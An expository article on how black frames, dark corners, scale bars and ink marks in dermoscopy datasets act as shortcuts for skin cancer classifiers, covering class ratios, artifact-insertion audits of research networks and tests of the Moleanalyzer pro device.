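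The team combined 2,000 existing labels with new ones to cover 4,001 images from the ISIC 2019 and ISIC 2020 datasets, all labelled by hand.

| Artifact | Benign (2,001 images) | Malignant (2,000 images) | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 5.20% | 26.05% | 5.01 |
| Hair | 47.88% | 43.40% | 0.91 |
| Other, such as bubbles, ink and patches | 21.29% | 40.90% | 1.92 |
| None | 26.89% | 13.40% | 0.50 |

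Frames appear on 104 benign and 521 malignant images. Hair is about nine times as common as frames on the benign images, but it is nearly as common on malignant images as on benign ones, so it is only weakly associated with the diagnosis. Rulers, at 1.39, fall between hair and frames.

If the images were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the frame's class ratio would run from about 4.1 to 6.1. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) is the source of the existing labels, which mark frames on 57 of 1,000 benign and 251 of 1,000 malignant images, a ratio of 4.4. Subtracting those counts from the 2025 totals gives a ratio of about 5.8 for the newer labels. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that large between the two halves.

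False positives in the frame labels also pull the ratio toward 1, while missing the same share of frames in both classes leaves it unchanged. Suppose frames were truly present in 26.05 percent of one class and 5.20 percent of the other, and a program wrongly reported a frame on 3 percent of the images without one. The measured percentages would be 28.3 and 8.0, and the ratio would fall from 5.0 to 3.5. An auditor who relies on a sensitive automatic detector may therefore underestimate the association.

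### How much of the 5.01 comes from merging datasets

The 2022 study drew its sample from a pool of 32,542 benign and 5,106 malignant images. ISIC 2020 has 584 melanomas and exactly 32,542 benign images, so the pool's benign images almost certainly all come from ISIC 2020. At most 584 of the malignant images can come from ISIC 2020, so at least 4,522 (89 percent) come from ISIC 2019.

Frames are much more common in ISIC 2019 than in the benign sample. Even if all 4,522 malignant images were among the 9,187 that Wegley and colleagues counted as vignetted, 4,665 of the other 20,809 images, or 22 percent, would also have a frame. That is more than four times the 5.20 percent in the benign sample. Their definition is broader, and the other images include some cancers, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Much of the 5.01 probably comes from comparing malignant images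 from one dataset with benign images from another.

This makes the ratio a poor estimate of how often dermatologists photograph cancers with a frame. It is still the right figure to use for a classifier trained on the merged data, because the classifier learns from whatever association those images contain.

### Counting types and sizes of frame separately

A second manual count shows that "frame" can be too broad a category. Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, labelled 9,810 ISIC images, half of them melanomas, so dividing the counts for the two classes gives the class ratio directly.

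| Type of frame | Melanoma | Other lesions | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corner, under 1% of the picture | 242 | 76 | 3.2 |
| Dark corner, small | 909 | 295 | 3.1 |
| Dark corner, medium | 488 | 95 | 5.1 |
| Dark corner, large | 423 | 103 | 4.1 |
| Black bars | 66 | 270 | 0.24 |
| Dark background from a non-contact device | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |

Dark corners of any size have a class ratio of 3.6. Straight black bars are instead about four times as common on the other lesions. Counting all borders together gives a ratio of 2.5, which understates the first association and hides the second. A network can learn both associations because curved and straight edges look different.

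Frame size can matter even when the ratio of frames between classes stays the same. The 2022 study trained image generators on ISIC pictures, as developers sometimes do to obtain more malignant examples. One generator put frames on 84 of 1,000 benign and 365 of 1,000 malignant images, a ratio of 4.3, about the same as in the real sample. But the benign frames were faint or only a few pixels wide, while the malignant images had large round frames or strong vignettes. Counting only whether a frame was present would have missed that large frames now appeared only in malignant images.

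### What a frame is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule turns the class ratio into a probability. It works with odds, the probability that a lesion is malignant divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after seeing a frame = odds before × class ratio

In a balanced dataset, the odds that an image is malignant are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at it. A frame raises them to 5.01 to 1, which is a probability of 5.01 ÷ 6.01, or 83 percent. In the hand count, 521 of the 625 framed images are malignant, which is also 83 percent.

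In screening, perhaps 2 percent of lesions are malignant, which gives starting odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 5.01 gives odds of 0.102 for a framed lesion, a probability of about 9 percent. In a group of 10,000 lesions, 52 of the 200 malignant lesions and 510 of the 9,800 benign ones would have a frame. A rule that calls every framed lesion malignant would be right for 83 percent of framed lesions in the balanced dataset but only about 9 percent in screening.

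The absence of a frame is much weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds by 73.95 ÷ 94.80, or 0.78, which lowers a 50 percent probability to 44 percent and a 2 percent probability to 1.6 percent. If a classifier uses the frame exactly as much as the count justifies and treats it as independent of the evidence in the lesion, adding a frame to an image that had none should multiply the odds by 5.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 6.4. This would raise a malignancy score of 0.1 to about 0.42. A larger increase would mean that the classifier gives the frame more weight than the hand count supports.

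*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) connects this arithmetic to training. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the cases it scores at 0.8 are diseased. Models tend to become calibrated within groups they can recognise. In the hand count, 83 percent of images with frames are malignant, compared with 44 percent of those without, and a network that learned to score the two groups differently would be accurate on that dataset.

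The disease may be more or less common at a new clinic, which changes the calculation even if the network uses no artifact. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) notes that a change in how common the disease is moves the decision threshold, even for a model whose internal features contain no trace of the scanner. Developers can correct for this by multiplying the odds from the balanced dataset by the odds of disease among the clinic's patients, which turns the 83 percent back into 9 percent.

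That correction works only if frames are related to cancer in the same way at the new clinic. The adjustment method of Nguyen and colleagues relies on a similar assumption, that images with the same diagnosis and recorded confounding factors look the same at every site. Frames can easily violate this assumption if nobody records the device. In a clinic where every image has a frame, the class ratio is 1, so the frame leaves the probability of cancer at 2 percent, but the corrected score would still be 9 percent, more than four times too high.

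### Repeating the count within each site

Comparing images from the same site removes the effect of pooling. The auditor needs each image's artifact label, diagnosis and source. DermArtifactDB can supply the artifact labels for ISIC 2019, because Gómez-Martínez and colleagues keyed them to the original image identifiers. The ISIC Archive supplies the diagnosis for each image in BCN20000, the Barcelona collection, along with details such as the patient's approximate age, the body site and whether there was a biopsy.

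If an image's source is missing, its dimensions can help identify the collection it came from. *Distributed Learning for Melanoma Classification using Personal Health Train* (2021) lists the three collections that make up ISIC 2019. HAM10000 images measure 600 by 450 pixels, Barcelona images measure 1,024 by 1,024, and the third collection has mixed sizes. Dimensions can therefore roughly separate the images by collection, but not by device.

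Grouping images by hospital is also too coarse. Nguyen and colleagues list a second Barcelona batch of 7,311 images in which only 2.4 percent are melanomas, compared with 40.4 percent in the first. Suppose frames appeared on 30 percent of the first batch and 5 percent of the second, regardless of diagnosis. Treating Barcelona as one site would then give a class ratio of 2.0, although the ratio within each batch is 1. An auditor should therefore split the images by time period and device as well as by hospital.

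The count itself has four steps:

1. Calculate the artifact ratio for each class within each site, along with the class ratio and its confidence interval.
2. List the sites where every image has the artifact, none does, or all images belong to one class. They can't show an association of their own, but they can create one in the pooled data.
3. Combine the sites into one adjusted ratio.
4. Compare the adjusted ratio with the pooled one.

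For the third step, epidemiologists commonly use the Mantel–Haenszel ratio. For each site *i*, let *a* be the number of malignant images with a frame, *b* the number of benign images with a frame, *m* all malignant images, *n* all benign images and *N* the total:

adjusted ratio = Σ(*a*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *N*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σ(*b*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *N*<sub>i</sub>)

In the pooling example, clinic A contributes 400 × 600 ÷ 1,000, or 240, to the numerator and 600 × 400 ÷ 1,000, also 240, to the denominator. Clinic B contributes nothing to either, so the adjusted ratio is 1, compared with the pooled 4.9. The separate ratios should still be checked, because associations in opposite directions at two sites can cancel out.

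The ratio is uncertain when a site has few images. With 100 images per class and frames on 26 malignant and 5 benign ones, the ratio is 5.2, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 13. Even this interval is too narrow if several images come from the same patient. ISIC 2020 has an average of 16 lesions per patient, probably often photographed with the same device, so an auditor should resample whole patients when calculating the interval.

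An adjusted ratio near 1 means that the frame mainly identifies the site. Training on the pooled dataset is still risky, because the frame and the diagnosis remain associated there, and the network can use the frame to infer where an image came from. This shortcut fails at any clinic with a different combination of equipment and patients.

If the ratio stays well above 1 within sites, something inside the clinics connects frames with cancer. Splitting the images by lesion size as well tests whether large lesions explain the association. Comparing only biopsied lesions removes some of the effect of closer documentation, since a doctor was usually concerned about the benign ones too. If the association disappears after one of these splits, the auditor has a likely cause. If it remains after both, a second device or a change in equipment over the years could still explain it, and the frame would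 have no medical meaning in that case either. An association within a clinic is harder to catch in testing, because it also holds for new patients there.

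## Adding the artifact to an image and measuring the change in prediction

To find out whether a trained classifier reacts to black frames, an auditor can add a frame to an image and compare the predictions before and after. A class ratio can't show this because it describes only the dataset. Mikołajczyk and colleagues introduced the test in 2020 as counterfactual bias insertion, to check a suspicion about frames that they had formed using GEBI. They add artifacts because removing them is much harder. Both versions of an image show the same lesion on the same patient, so differences between clinics or patients can't explain a change in the score.

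### Procedure and measures

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the test in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on every test image and store the predictions.
2. Add the artifact to a copy of every image.
3. Run the classifier on the copies.
4. Compare the two predictions for each image.

The simplest comparison is the mean score change. If *s*<sub>k</sub> is the malignancy score of image *k*, *s*′<sub>k</sub> its score with the artifact and *n* the number of images, then

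mean score change = Σ(*s*′<sub>k</sub> − *s*<sub>k</sub>) ÷ *n*

A change of 0.32 is 32 percentage points. Increases and decreases can cancel out in this mean, so it helps to calculate the mean absolute change as well.

The second measure counts switched predictions. If *c*<sub>k</sub> is the predicted class of the original image and *c*′<sub>k</sub> the predicted class of the copy, then

switched(*k*) = 1 if *c*′<sub>k</sub> ≠ *c*<sub>k</sub>, and 0 otherwise

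An auditor should count switches from benign to malignant separately from switches from malignant to benign. The first kind causes a false alarm when the mole is harmless, while the second may leave a melanoma untreated. The formula doesn't include the true diagnosis, so a switch counts even when it corrects a mistake. The count also depends on the threshold. A score that rises from 0.1 to 0.45 is a switch at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5, so the test should use the same threshold as the clinic will.

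The third measure is the drop in F1, a score that combines sensitivity with precision, the share of images called malignant that really are malignant. With *TP* for malignant images called malignant, *FP* for benign images called malignant and *FN* for malignant images called benign,

F1 = 2*TP* ÷ (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

The drop is the F1 on the original images minus the F1 on the copies.

F1 can change little even when an artifact changes many predictions, so F1 alone can understate the artifact's effect. If a frame raises every score by one band in the earlier invented example of 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, 40 of the 200 predictions switch to malignant at a threshold of 0.5. Fifteen of these are cancers that the classifier had missed, and 25 are new false alarms. F1 falls only from 82.1 to 80.9 percent, because the newly detected cancers nearly offset the false alarms.

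### The 2020 experiment with frames, rulers and red circles

The first test used a DenseNet121 convolutional network with an AUC of 0.869, the same classifier that Mikołajczyk and colleagues had examined with GEBI. They added the same black frame to every image, in the same size and position. In separate copies of the images, they added either ruler marks that varied slightly in size, angle and position, or a single red circle at a random place on the skin or the lesion. Red circles do not occur in the ISIC archive, so the network could not have learned to associate them with a diagnosis.

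| Added mark | Lesions | Average change (points) | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Benign | 32.04 | 63.66 |
| Black frame | Malignant | 30.77 | 62.43 |
| Ruler | Benign | 1.23 | 19.91 |
| Ruler | Malignant | 2.21 | 22.01 |
| Red circle | Benign | 1.50 | 12.78 |
| Red circle | Malignant | 2.27 | 15.51 |

Frames changed the scores far more than rulers or red circles did, and pushed them toward malignant. Rulers had about the same average effect as red circles, so that average could be this network's response to any small mark. But the largest changes from rulers were bigger than the largest from red circles, and rulers switched a few predictions from malignant to benign. Red circles switched the prediction to malignant for about 1.5 percent of images. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that the network may have confused them with the dots, blobs and streaks that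 dermatologists look for in melanoma.

When the team added the frame, the number of benign lesions that the network called malignant rose from 31 to 228. Dividing the increase of 197 by 884 images gives the often-quoted 22 percent. This figure is smaller than the average change of 32 points might suggest because many benign lesions start with low scores. A lesion at 0.1 that rises by 0.32 is still below the threshold of 0.5.

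The paper first describes the 884 images as randomly selected malignant and benign lesions, then uses 884 as the number of benign ones. If all 884 were benign, the frame reduced specificity from 96.5 to 74.2 percent. If some were malignant, there were fewer benign images, and the frame switched more than 22 percent of them, or 45 percent if the split was even. The 197 is a net increase, so any images that switched the other way would raise the total number of switches. There is a smaller discrepancy in the average change, which the paper gives as 33 percent in one place and about 32 points in another.

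The largest change gives some idea of how much weight the network put on the frame. Multiplying the odds of malignancy by a factor *k* can move a score by at most

(√*k* − 1) ÷ (√*k* + 1)

Based on the hand count of 4,001 ISIC images, adding a frame should multiply the predicted odds of cancer by about 6.4, which can change the predicted probability by at most 43 percentage points. The 63.66-point change for that benign lesion requires a factor of at least 20, more than three times as large. This comparison is rough because the count is newer than the network, and frames may have predicted cancer more strongly in the network's training data.

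### The 2025 repetition with three networks

In 2025 Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues repeated the test with five different frames on two convolutional networks, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2, and on a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and weighs how relevant each is to the others. The results below are averages over the five frames for networks not specially trained to ignore frames.

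| Network | Predictions switched | Share of switches from benign to malignant | F1 without added frame | F1 with added frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 25.6% | 99.2% | 88.18% | 51.88% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 95.3% | 86.56% | 73.81% |
| Vision transformer | 66.6% | 100.0% | 88.85% | 32.22% |

Of the three networks, the transformer had the highest F1 on the original images but was also by far the most affected by added frames. Anyone choosing a network by ordinary test results would therefore have chosen it.

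A 2023 version of the paper contains the same figures, but the note explaining its table swaps the two directions. The transformer switched 5,014 predictions on average, and these must have gone from benign to malignant, because it couldn't have reached an F1 of 88.85 percent if it had called nearly that many images malignant beforehand.

The paper names ISIC 2020 as its dataset, but the test images probably came from a larger pool. Its counts and percentages imply about 7,530 test images, which matches the test set that Mikołajczyk and colleagues drew in 2022 from ISIC 2019 and ISIC 2020 combined, with 6,509 benign and 1,021 malignant images. A test set of that size with ISIC 2020's share of melanomas would contain only about 130 malignant images, too few for the transformer's F1 to stay as high as 32 percent after so many switches. If the training images came from the same pool, much of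 the association between frames and cancer in the training data probably comes from merging the two datasets.

These numbers also show that F1 dropped because adding frames mostly produced false alarms. Suppose the transformer initially detected 900 of the 1,021 malignant images and wrongly flagged 105 benign ones, for an F1 of 88.8 percent. If 5,014 benign predictions then switch to malignant, including those for all 121 missed cancers, sensitivity rises to 100 percent, but specificity falls from 98 to 23 percent and F1 falls to 29 percent, close to the reported average.

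If the network had learned to associate frames with melanoma, the greater danger to patients would be a melanoma without a frame. Adding frames does not test this directly, because it only measures how scores change when a frame appears. However, adding an artifact associated with benign lesions can make a classifier miss cancers. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case from Nauta and colleagues, whose classifier misdiagnosed significantly more malignant lesions after the team inserted coloured patches beside them.

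### Whether the type of network explains the difference

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues suspect that the transformer's predictions changed so much because of its design. A convolutional network applies small filters to one area of the image at a time, which may limit the effect of an artifact at the edge. A transformer compares patches from the whole image at once, so a frame around the image could attract more attention.

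This is a conjecture, and their experiments offer only limited support for it. In a second task, they added glasses to photographs of faces and used the same three types of network to classify the person's sex. This time the transformer was the least affected. Adding glasses switched 2.3 percent of its predictions, compared with 7.8 percent for DenseNet121 and 6.9 percent for EfficientNet-B2. Glasses occupy one part of the picture, so the result fits the idea that transformers are mainly sensitive to artifacts that surround the image.

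But the two convolutional networks differed almost fourfold in their reaction to frames, which their use of small filters can't explain. The team also trained the transformer at one-tenth the learning rate of the other two. Separating these causes would require training each design several times and comparing the effect of a frame with that of a compact mark covering the same number of pixels.

The glasses experiment also shows that an artifact more strongly associated with a class does not always change more predictions. Glasses were 7.8 times as common on men as on women, compared with a class ratio of 5.0 for frames, yet frames switched far more predictions in two of the three networks. A face contains much other evidence of a person's sex, and all three networks classified sex with an F1 above 96 percent.

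### Frame size, shape and softness

The 2020 result applies to a single frame. In 2022 Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted five frames separately and found that large frames usually switched predictions from benign to malignant, while thin ones usually switched them from malignant to benign.

One possible reason is that a thin rectangular frame looks like straight black bars. Pewton and Yap found that these bars, unlike dark corners, were less common on melanomas. The 2022 experiment did not test this explanation.

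The five frames switched an average of 129 predictions in the EfficientNet-B2 network trained on real images, but the median was only 77. At least three frames therefore switched 77 predictions or fewer, and at least one switched more than 200. An auditor who tried only one frame could have called the same network either fairly robust or clearly sensitive. It is better to test several frames from each size class, including straight bars, and report each result separately, because an average over frames that push predictions in opposite directions can be close to zero.

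Real frames also differ in softness. A simple black mask with a round hole gives a dark corner with a hard edge, which Pewton and colleagues call binary. They also developed a softer version:

1. Place the black mask over the image.
2. Blur the whole result.
3. Draw a slightly smaller circle with the same centre.
4. Restore the original pixels inside the smaller circle and keep the blurred ones outside it.

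A soft-edged frame can be drawn with two circles, one inside the other, so that the ring between them fades from skin to black. A smaller inner circle makes the fade wider. If hard-edged and soft-edged frames change the score by similar amounts, the sharp edge is probably not the cause. If only the hard-edged frame changes the score, the result may have little bearing on images from real dermatoscopes, whose frames often fade.

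The auditor should add the frame before the software resizes or crops the image, as a camera would. A frame 4 pixels wide on a 1,024-pixel image shrinks to less than 1 pixel when the software reduces the image to 224 pixels, the input size of the transformer in the 2025 experiment. A 4-pixel frame added after resizing would be much more prominent than the one the classifier receives in practice.

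### Covered lesions and visible pasting edges

The test is meant to change only the artifact. Mikołajczyk and colleagues note that black frames usually leave the lesion uncovered, but a thick frame can hide the edge of a large lesion. The score may then change because the classifier has lost medical information. Since melanomas tend to be large, this could happen more often in malignant images and make the classifier appear to respond differently to frames in the two classes. An outline of each lesion lets the auditor find the images where the frame covers part of the lesion and report them separately.

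A pasted frame also differs from a real one in scale. A photographer usually gets a larger frame by zooming out, which makes the lesion smaller in the picture. Pasting leaves the lesion at its original size and can produce a close-up with a thick frame, which may be rare in the training data. Shrinking the picture before adding the frame would look more natural, but it would also change the lesion's apparent size. An auditor can separate the two effects by making a third version with the smaller lesion and no frame, filling the extra space with skin.

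Another option is to start with an image that has no lesion. Janizek and colleagues drew ink marks on generated pictures of plain skin, and also tested scalp and face backgrounds. The mark can't cover a lesion in such a picture, but this test also can't measure how the mark combines with the evidence from a real lesion. If the model's prompt includes example cases, these have to stay the same before and after the change.

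Pasting an artifact into an image can also leave traces. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) define a useful counterfactual image as one that changes specific features but not others. They generated altered pictures of faces and found that people could not tell them from reconstructed ones. They used reconstructions rather than original photographs for the comparison, so both sets had been through the image-generating software.

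If the auditor adds a frame to an image and saves the copy as a compressed file, the original should be compressed the same way, or the two will differ in more than the frame. Even then, a network may detect an edge where the pasted frame meets the image that people don't notice. A more direct check is to take images with real frames and paste an artificial frame of the same size over each one. If the artificial frame is a good imitation, the scores should barely change.

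The 2025 test added a frame to every image, but the hand count suggests that about 8 percent already had one. For these images, the added frame may have changed the predictions little, which would also dilute the main result. Testing only frameless images gives a clearer estimate of the effect of adding a frame.

### Control marks and planted shortcuts

Any change to an image can alter a classifier's prediction, so the effect of adding a frame has to be compared with that of another change. In 2020 the comparison was a red circle, which had not appeared in training images of either diagnosis. However, the circle covers far fewer pixels than a frame and sometimes lies on the lesion. The difference between 32 points for the frame and 1.5 for the circle could therefore reflect the frame's size as well as what the network had learned about frames.

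A closer control would have the same shape and area as the frame but a colour that no dermatoscope produces, such as bright blue. White would be a poor choice because some real frames are white. The control mark should also be absent from the training data. Rane and colleagues used an artificial timestamp in this way when they tested ICON and other concept methods.

The opposite control is a network with a known shortcut. Rane and colleagues removed the 795 ISIC 2019 images that had a natural microscope-lens mark, then made versions of the dataset in which between 0 and 90 percent of the melanoma images had an artificial one. They trained a network on each version and tested it on images with the mark added to the same share of melanomas, then on the same images without the mark. They compared the network's balanced accuracy on the two sets, which is the share of correct answers for each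 diagnosis, averaged across the diagnoses.

The mark raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 points in the network trained with it on 10 percent of melanomas, by about 1.3 points in the one trained with it on 40 percent, and by 7.0 points in the one trained with it on 90 percent. These increases look small because balanced accuracy averages over nine diagnoses, and only the melanoma images differed between the two tests. An increase of 1.3 points is equivalent to roughly 12 points of melanoma sensitivity, and an increase of 7.0 points to about 60. An auditor who sees only a small change in an overall average should therefore look at each diagnosis separately.

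A developer can check an insertion test by first running it on networks trained with the artifact on different shares of the melanoma images. If the test measures no change in the predictions of a network trained with the artifact on most melanomas, the inserted artifact or the measurement is faulty. If the measured change grows with the share of melanomas that carry the artifact, the developer can also use these results as a scale for judging the network under audit.

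### Repeating the training

Networks with the same design can react differently to added frames. Adding frames changed about 1.7 percent of EfficientNet-B2's predictions in the 2022 test and 6.7 percent in the 2025 test. Both tests used five frames and about 7,530 images. The 2022 network trained for up to 20 passes through the data and reached an F1 of 92.0 percent without added frames. The 2025 network trained for five passes and reached 86.6 percent. Longer training may explain the difference, but so may the choice of frames or chance.

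In 2022, Mikołajczyk and colleagues concluded that well-trained models are less likely to switch their predictions, even if their training data are biased. The transformer result shows that this does not hold reliably across model designs.

The number of frame switches also depends on the training images. In the same 2022 experiment, adding 15,000 malignant images from one type of generator reduced the average from 129 to 59. Using another type raised it to 223, and training only on generated images gave 290 or 413. The experiment used only one network for each training set, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

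The 2025 results list two F1 values for DenseNet121 trained without added artifacts and tested on the original images, 88.18 percent in the frame experiment and 89.62 percent in the ruler experiment. These presumably come from two training runs of the same procedure, so the gap of 1.4 points suggests how much F1 can vary by chance. Variation of this size is small beside the 36-point drop that frames caused in DenseNet121, but it could account for a drop of a point or two.

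Averaging over five frames does not remove this uncertainty, because all five tests use the same trained network. A confidence interval based on the number of images doesn't remove it either. For 197 switches in 884 images, the 95 percent interval is about 19.5 to 25 percent, but it describes only that network. A developer who wants to know how frames affect networks trained with a given procedure has to train several from different random starting points and report the range. An auditor of a finished product needs to test only the network that the clinic will use, but has to repeat the test whenever the manufacturer retrains it.

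## How a marketed skin cancer classifier reacted to dark corners, scale bars and ink

The tests above used research models, but dermatologists in Heidelberg ran similar tests on Moleanalyzer pro, a classifier that the German company FotoFinder sells in Europe as a medical device. The software classifies a lesion as suspicious if its malignancy score is above 0.5. Three studies compared images of the same lesions with and without a mark, and in each study some marks caused many false alarms. The results apply to the versions on the market at the time, the last of them in 2021.

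### Three tests of the same product

In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) started with pictures of 233 lesions without dark corners. They digitally made three more versions of each picture, with a small, medium or large dark corner, which brought the total to 932 images. Winkler and colleagues used the same approach for scale bars, adding six bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions.

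In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions before and after drawing on the skin with gentian violet, a dye used in surgical pens. They cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink. The table shows the main results, with false alarm counts calculated from the published percentages.

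| Images | False alarms among benign lesions | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dark corner | 6 of 173 | 96.5% | 90.0% | 0.961 |
| Large dark corner | 21 of 173 | 87.9% | 96.7% | 0.962 |
| No scale bar | 13 of 107 | 87.9% | 87.0% | 0.953 |
| Four most disruptive scale bars | 60 to 107 of 107 | 0% to 43.9% | 87.0% to 95.7% | as low as 0.520 |
| No ink | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 95.7% | 0.969 |
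| Ink | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 100% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 100% | 0.993 |

Small and medium dark corners made little difference. Large ones caused 15 more false alarms, but the software also detected four more of the 60 cancers. The extra detections were not statistically significant, and could hardly have been with so few cancers. Even if only four cancers changed classification, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

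If the study's rates held in a screening program where 200 of 10,000 lesions were malignant, large dark corners on every image would lead the classifier to raise about 850 more false alarms and detect about 13 more cancers. The share of flagged lesions that are malignant would fall from 35 to 14 percent.

At least 19 of the 233 predictions switched, or about 8 percent. In the 2025 frame test, which used different frames, 6.7 percent of EfficientNet-B2's predictions and 25.6 percent of DenseNet121's switched.

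Scale bars had a much larger effect than dark corners. Four of the six scale bars significantly reduced specificity, and with the worst one the software classified all 107 moles as malignant. In the 2020 research network, frames had the larger effect, raising scores by about 32 points on average, while rulers raised them by only 1 or 2. An auditor therefore can't infer from one network which artifact will matter most in another.

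The worst scale bar also changed how the software ranked the lesions. With that bar, the software flagged all 107 moles but missed at least one of the 23 melanomas, so at least one melanoma scored below every mole. No melanoma can have scored that low in the images without a bar. The AUC for those images was 0.953, which means that the mole scored higher in only about 116 of the 2,461 pairs of a melanoma and a mole. The software missed three melanomas in those images and flagged 13 moles, so each missed melanoma scored below at least 13 moles. If one of them had scored below all 107, at least 133 pairs would have been in the wrong order.

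Ink raised the share of moles that the software called malignant from 15.9 to 54.2 percent. Heatmaps linked the false alarms to the blue markings. Cropping out the ink reduced the false alarms to 3, fewer than the 17 for the original pictures without ink. Cropping also enlarges the lesion and removes surrounding skin, and either change could have improved the result. Cropping the unmarked pictures in the same way would have separated these effects from the removal of the ink.

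### Why AUC can stay the same while decisions change

Large dark corners reduced specificity by almost nine points and left the AUC at 0.96, much like the frames in the earlier example with score bands. Individual scores show why this happens. Suppose that a mark adds 0.20 to the scores of three melanomas and four moles:

| Lesion | Score without the mark | Score with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma A | 0.45 | 0.65 |
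| Melanoma B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Melanoma C | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mole D | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mole E | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Mole F | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mole G | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Without the mark, the melanoma scores higher than the mole in 11 of the 12 melanoma–mole pairs, all except melanoma A with mole G, so the AUC is 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92. With the mark, the same 11 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is still 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the number of moles called malignant rises from one to three, which lowers specificity from 75 to 25 percent. Sensitivity rises from 67 to 100 percent.

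The reason is that AUC depends only on comparisons between lesions. If *m* is the score of a melanoma, *b* the score of a mole and *c* the constant, then

*m* + *c* > *b* + *c* exactly when *m* > *b*

The classifier calls a lesion malignant when its score exceeds a fixed threshold *t*. If a mark adds *c* to a lesion's original score *b*, the lesion counts as malignant when *b* + *c* > *t*, or equivalently when *b* > *t* − *c*. Adding 0.20 to every score therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Real scores can't exceed 1, so a mark can't add the full constant to a score already near 1. But any change that keeps the lesions in the same order, such as multiplying the odds of malignancy by a fixed number, also leaves the AUC unchanged.

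Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, changed the threshold on the same product. They gave it a dermoscopic image and an ordinary close-up photograph of each of 350 lesions, and the close-ups mostly received lower scores. At the usual threshold of 0.5, sensitivity on the close-ups was 60.5 percent and specificity was 79.4 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.31 raised sensitivity to 69.7 percent and reduced specificity to 74.8 percent. The AUC stayed at 0.780 because the scores did not change.

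Reporting only the AUC would thus have hidden the effect of large dark corners and made the effect of ink look mild. With ink, the AUC was still 0.922, which most readers would consider very good, although the software flagged more than half of the moles. The AUC does help show whether a new threshold could correct the decisions. For images with large dark corners it probably could, because the software still separated malignant from benign lesions as well as it did without them. For images with the scale bar, where the AUC was 0.520, no threshold would do much better than guessing.

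A separate threshold for images with dark corners would work only if the software could reliably recognise those images. The unchanged AUC also depends on the study's design, in which every image in a set had the same mark. When only some images have the mark, the AUC can rise or fall, as in the earlier example.

### How much the three studies can establish

For large dark corners, the 95 percent interval for the drop in specificity is about 4.5 to 13 points, assuming no benign lesion switched from a malignant to a benign classification. The drops caused by ink and by the four scale bars are far too large to be due to chance.

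The samples are too small to rule out weaker effects. If a small or medium dark corner had caused five more false alarms among the 173 benign lesions and prevented none, the increase of about 3 percentage points would still not have been significant in an exact test. The scale bar and ink studies had only 23 melanomas each, so they provide little information about missed cancers. Without a scale bar, the 95 percent interval for sensitivity ran from 67.9 to 95.5 percent.

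Those two studies may not be independent either. Both had 107 moles and 23 melanomas and the same trial registration number, so they probably used the same lesions. Sensitivity on unmarked images was 95.7 percent in the ink study and 87.0 percent in the scale bar study. If the lesions were the same, part of that difference may come from a software update, since the ink study used a network trained on more than 120,000 images and the scale bar study used one trained on more than 150,000.

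The digital dark corners and scale bars may differ from real ones, as may the pasted frames in the earlier tests. Real ink avoids this problem but requires a second photograph, in which the pressure, lighting or lens position may differ slightly. Such differences are unlikely to have caused 41 extra false alarms, but a second set of photographs without ink would have measured their effect.

Pewton and Yap found large dark corners on 526 of the 9,810 ISIC images they labelled, or about 5 percent. If the Heidelberg group's size classes are similar, most images with a dark corner would fall in the range where the software was fairly stable. But if a clinic's equipment always produces a large dark corner, all of its images would fall outside that range.

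The training images are not public, so nobody outside the company can calculate their class ratios. Winkler, Fink and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training data, but they could not show this from the software's scores.

### Later versions and tests in clinics

FotoFinder's June 2024 user manual covers Moleanalyzer pro from version 6.1 onward (FotoFinder, 2024). The three artifact studies are at least three years older, and the published studies don't establish whether the company changed the network in response, so a clinic can't assume that its current version reacts the same way or that the problem is gone.

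A later study did not necessarily test a later version of the classifier. The 2025 comparison of close-ups and dermoscopic images describes a network trained on 129,487 images, fewer than were reported for the network in the scale bar study four years earlier. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) tested version 3.4.1.0 in two Australian skin cancer clinics. Recruitment continued until August 2024, after the manual for version 6.1 had come out.

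The Australian results were much worse than the Heidelberg ones. Doctors photographed 373 suspicious lesions using a dermatoscope with the software built in, then removed the lesions for laboratory examination. The software detected 72 of the 114 melanomas (63.2 percent) and correctly cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (53.7 percent). The AUC was 0.615 in one clinic and 0.602 in the other.

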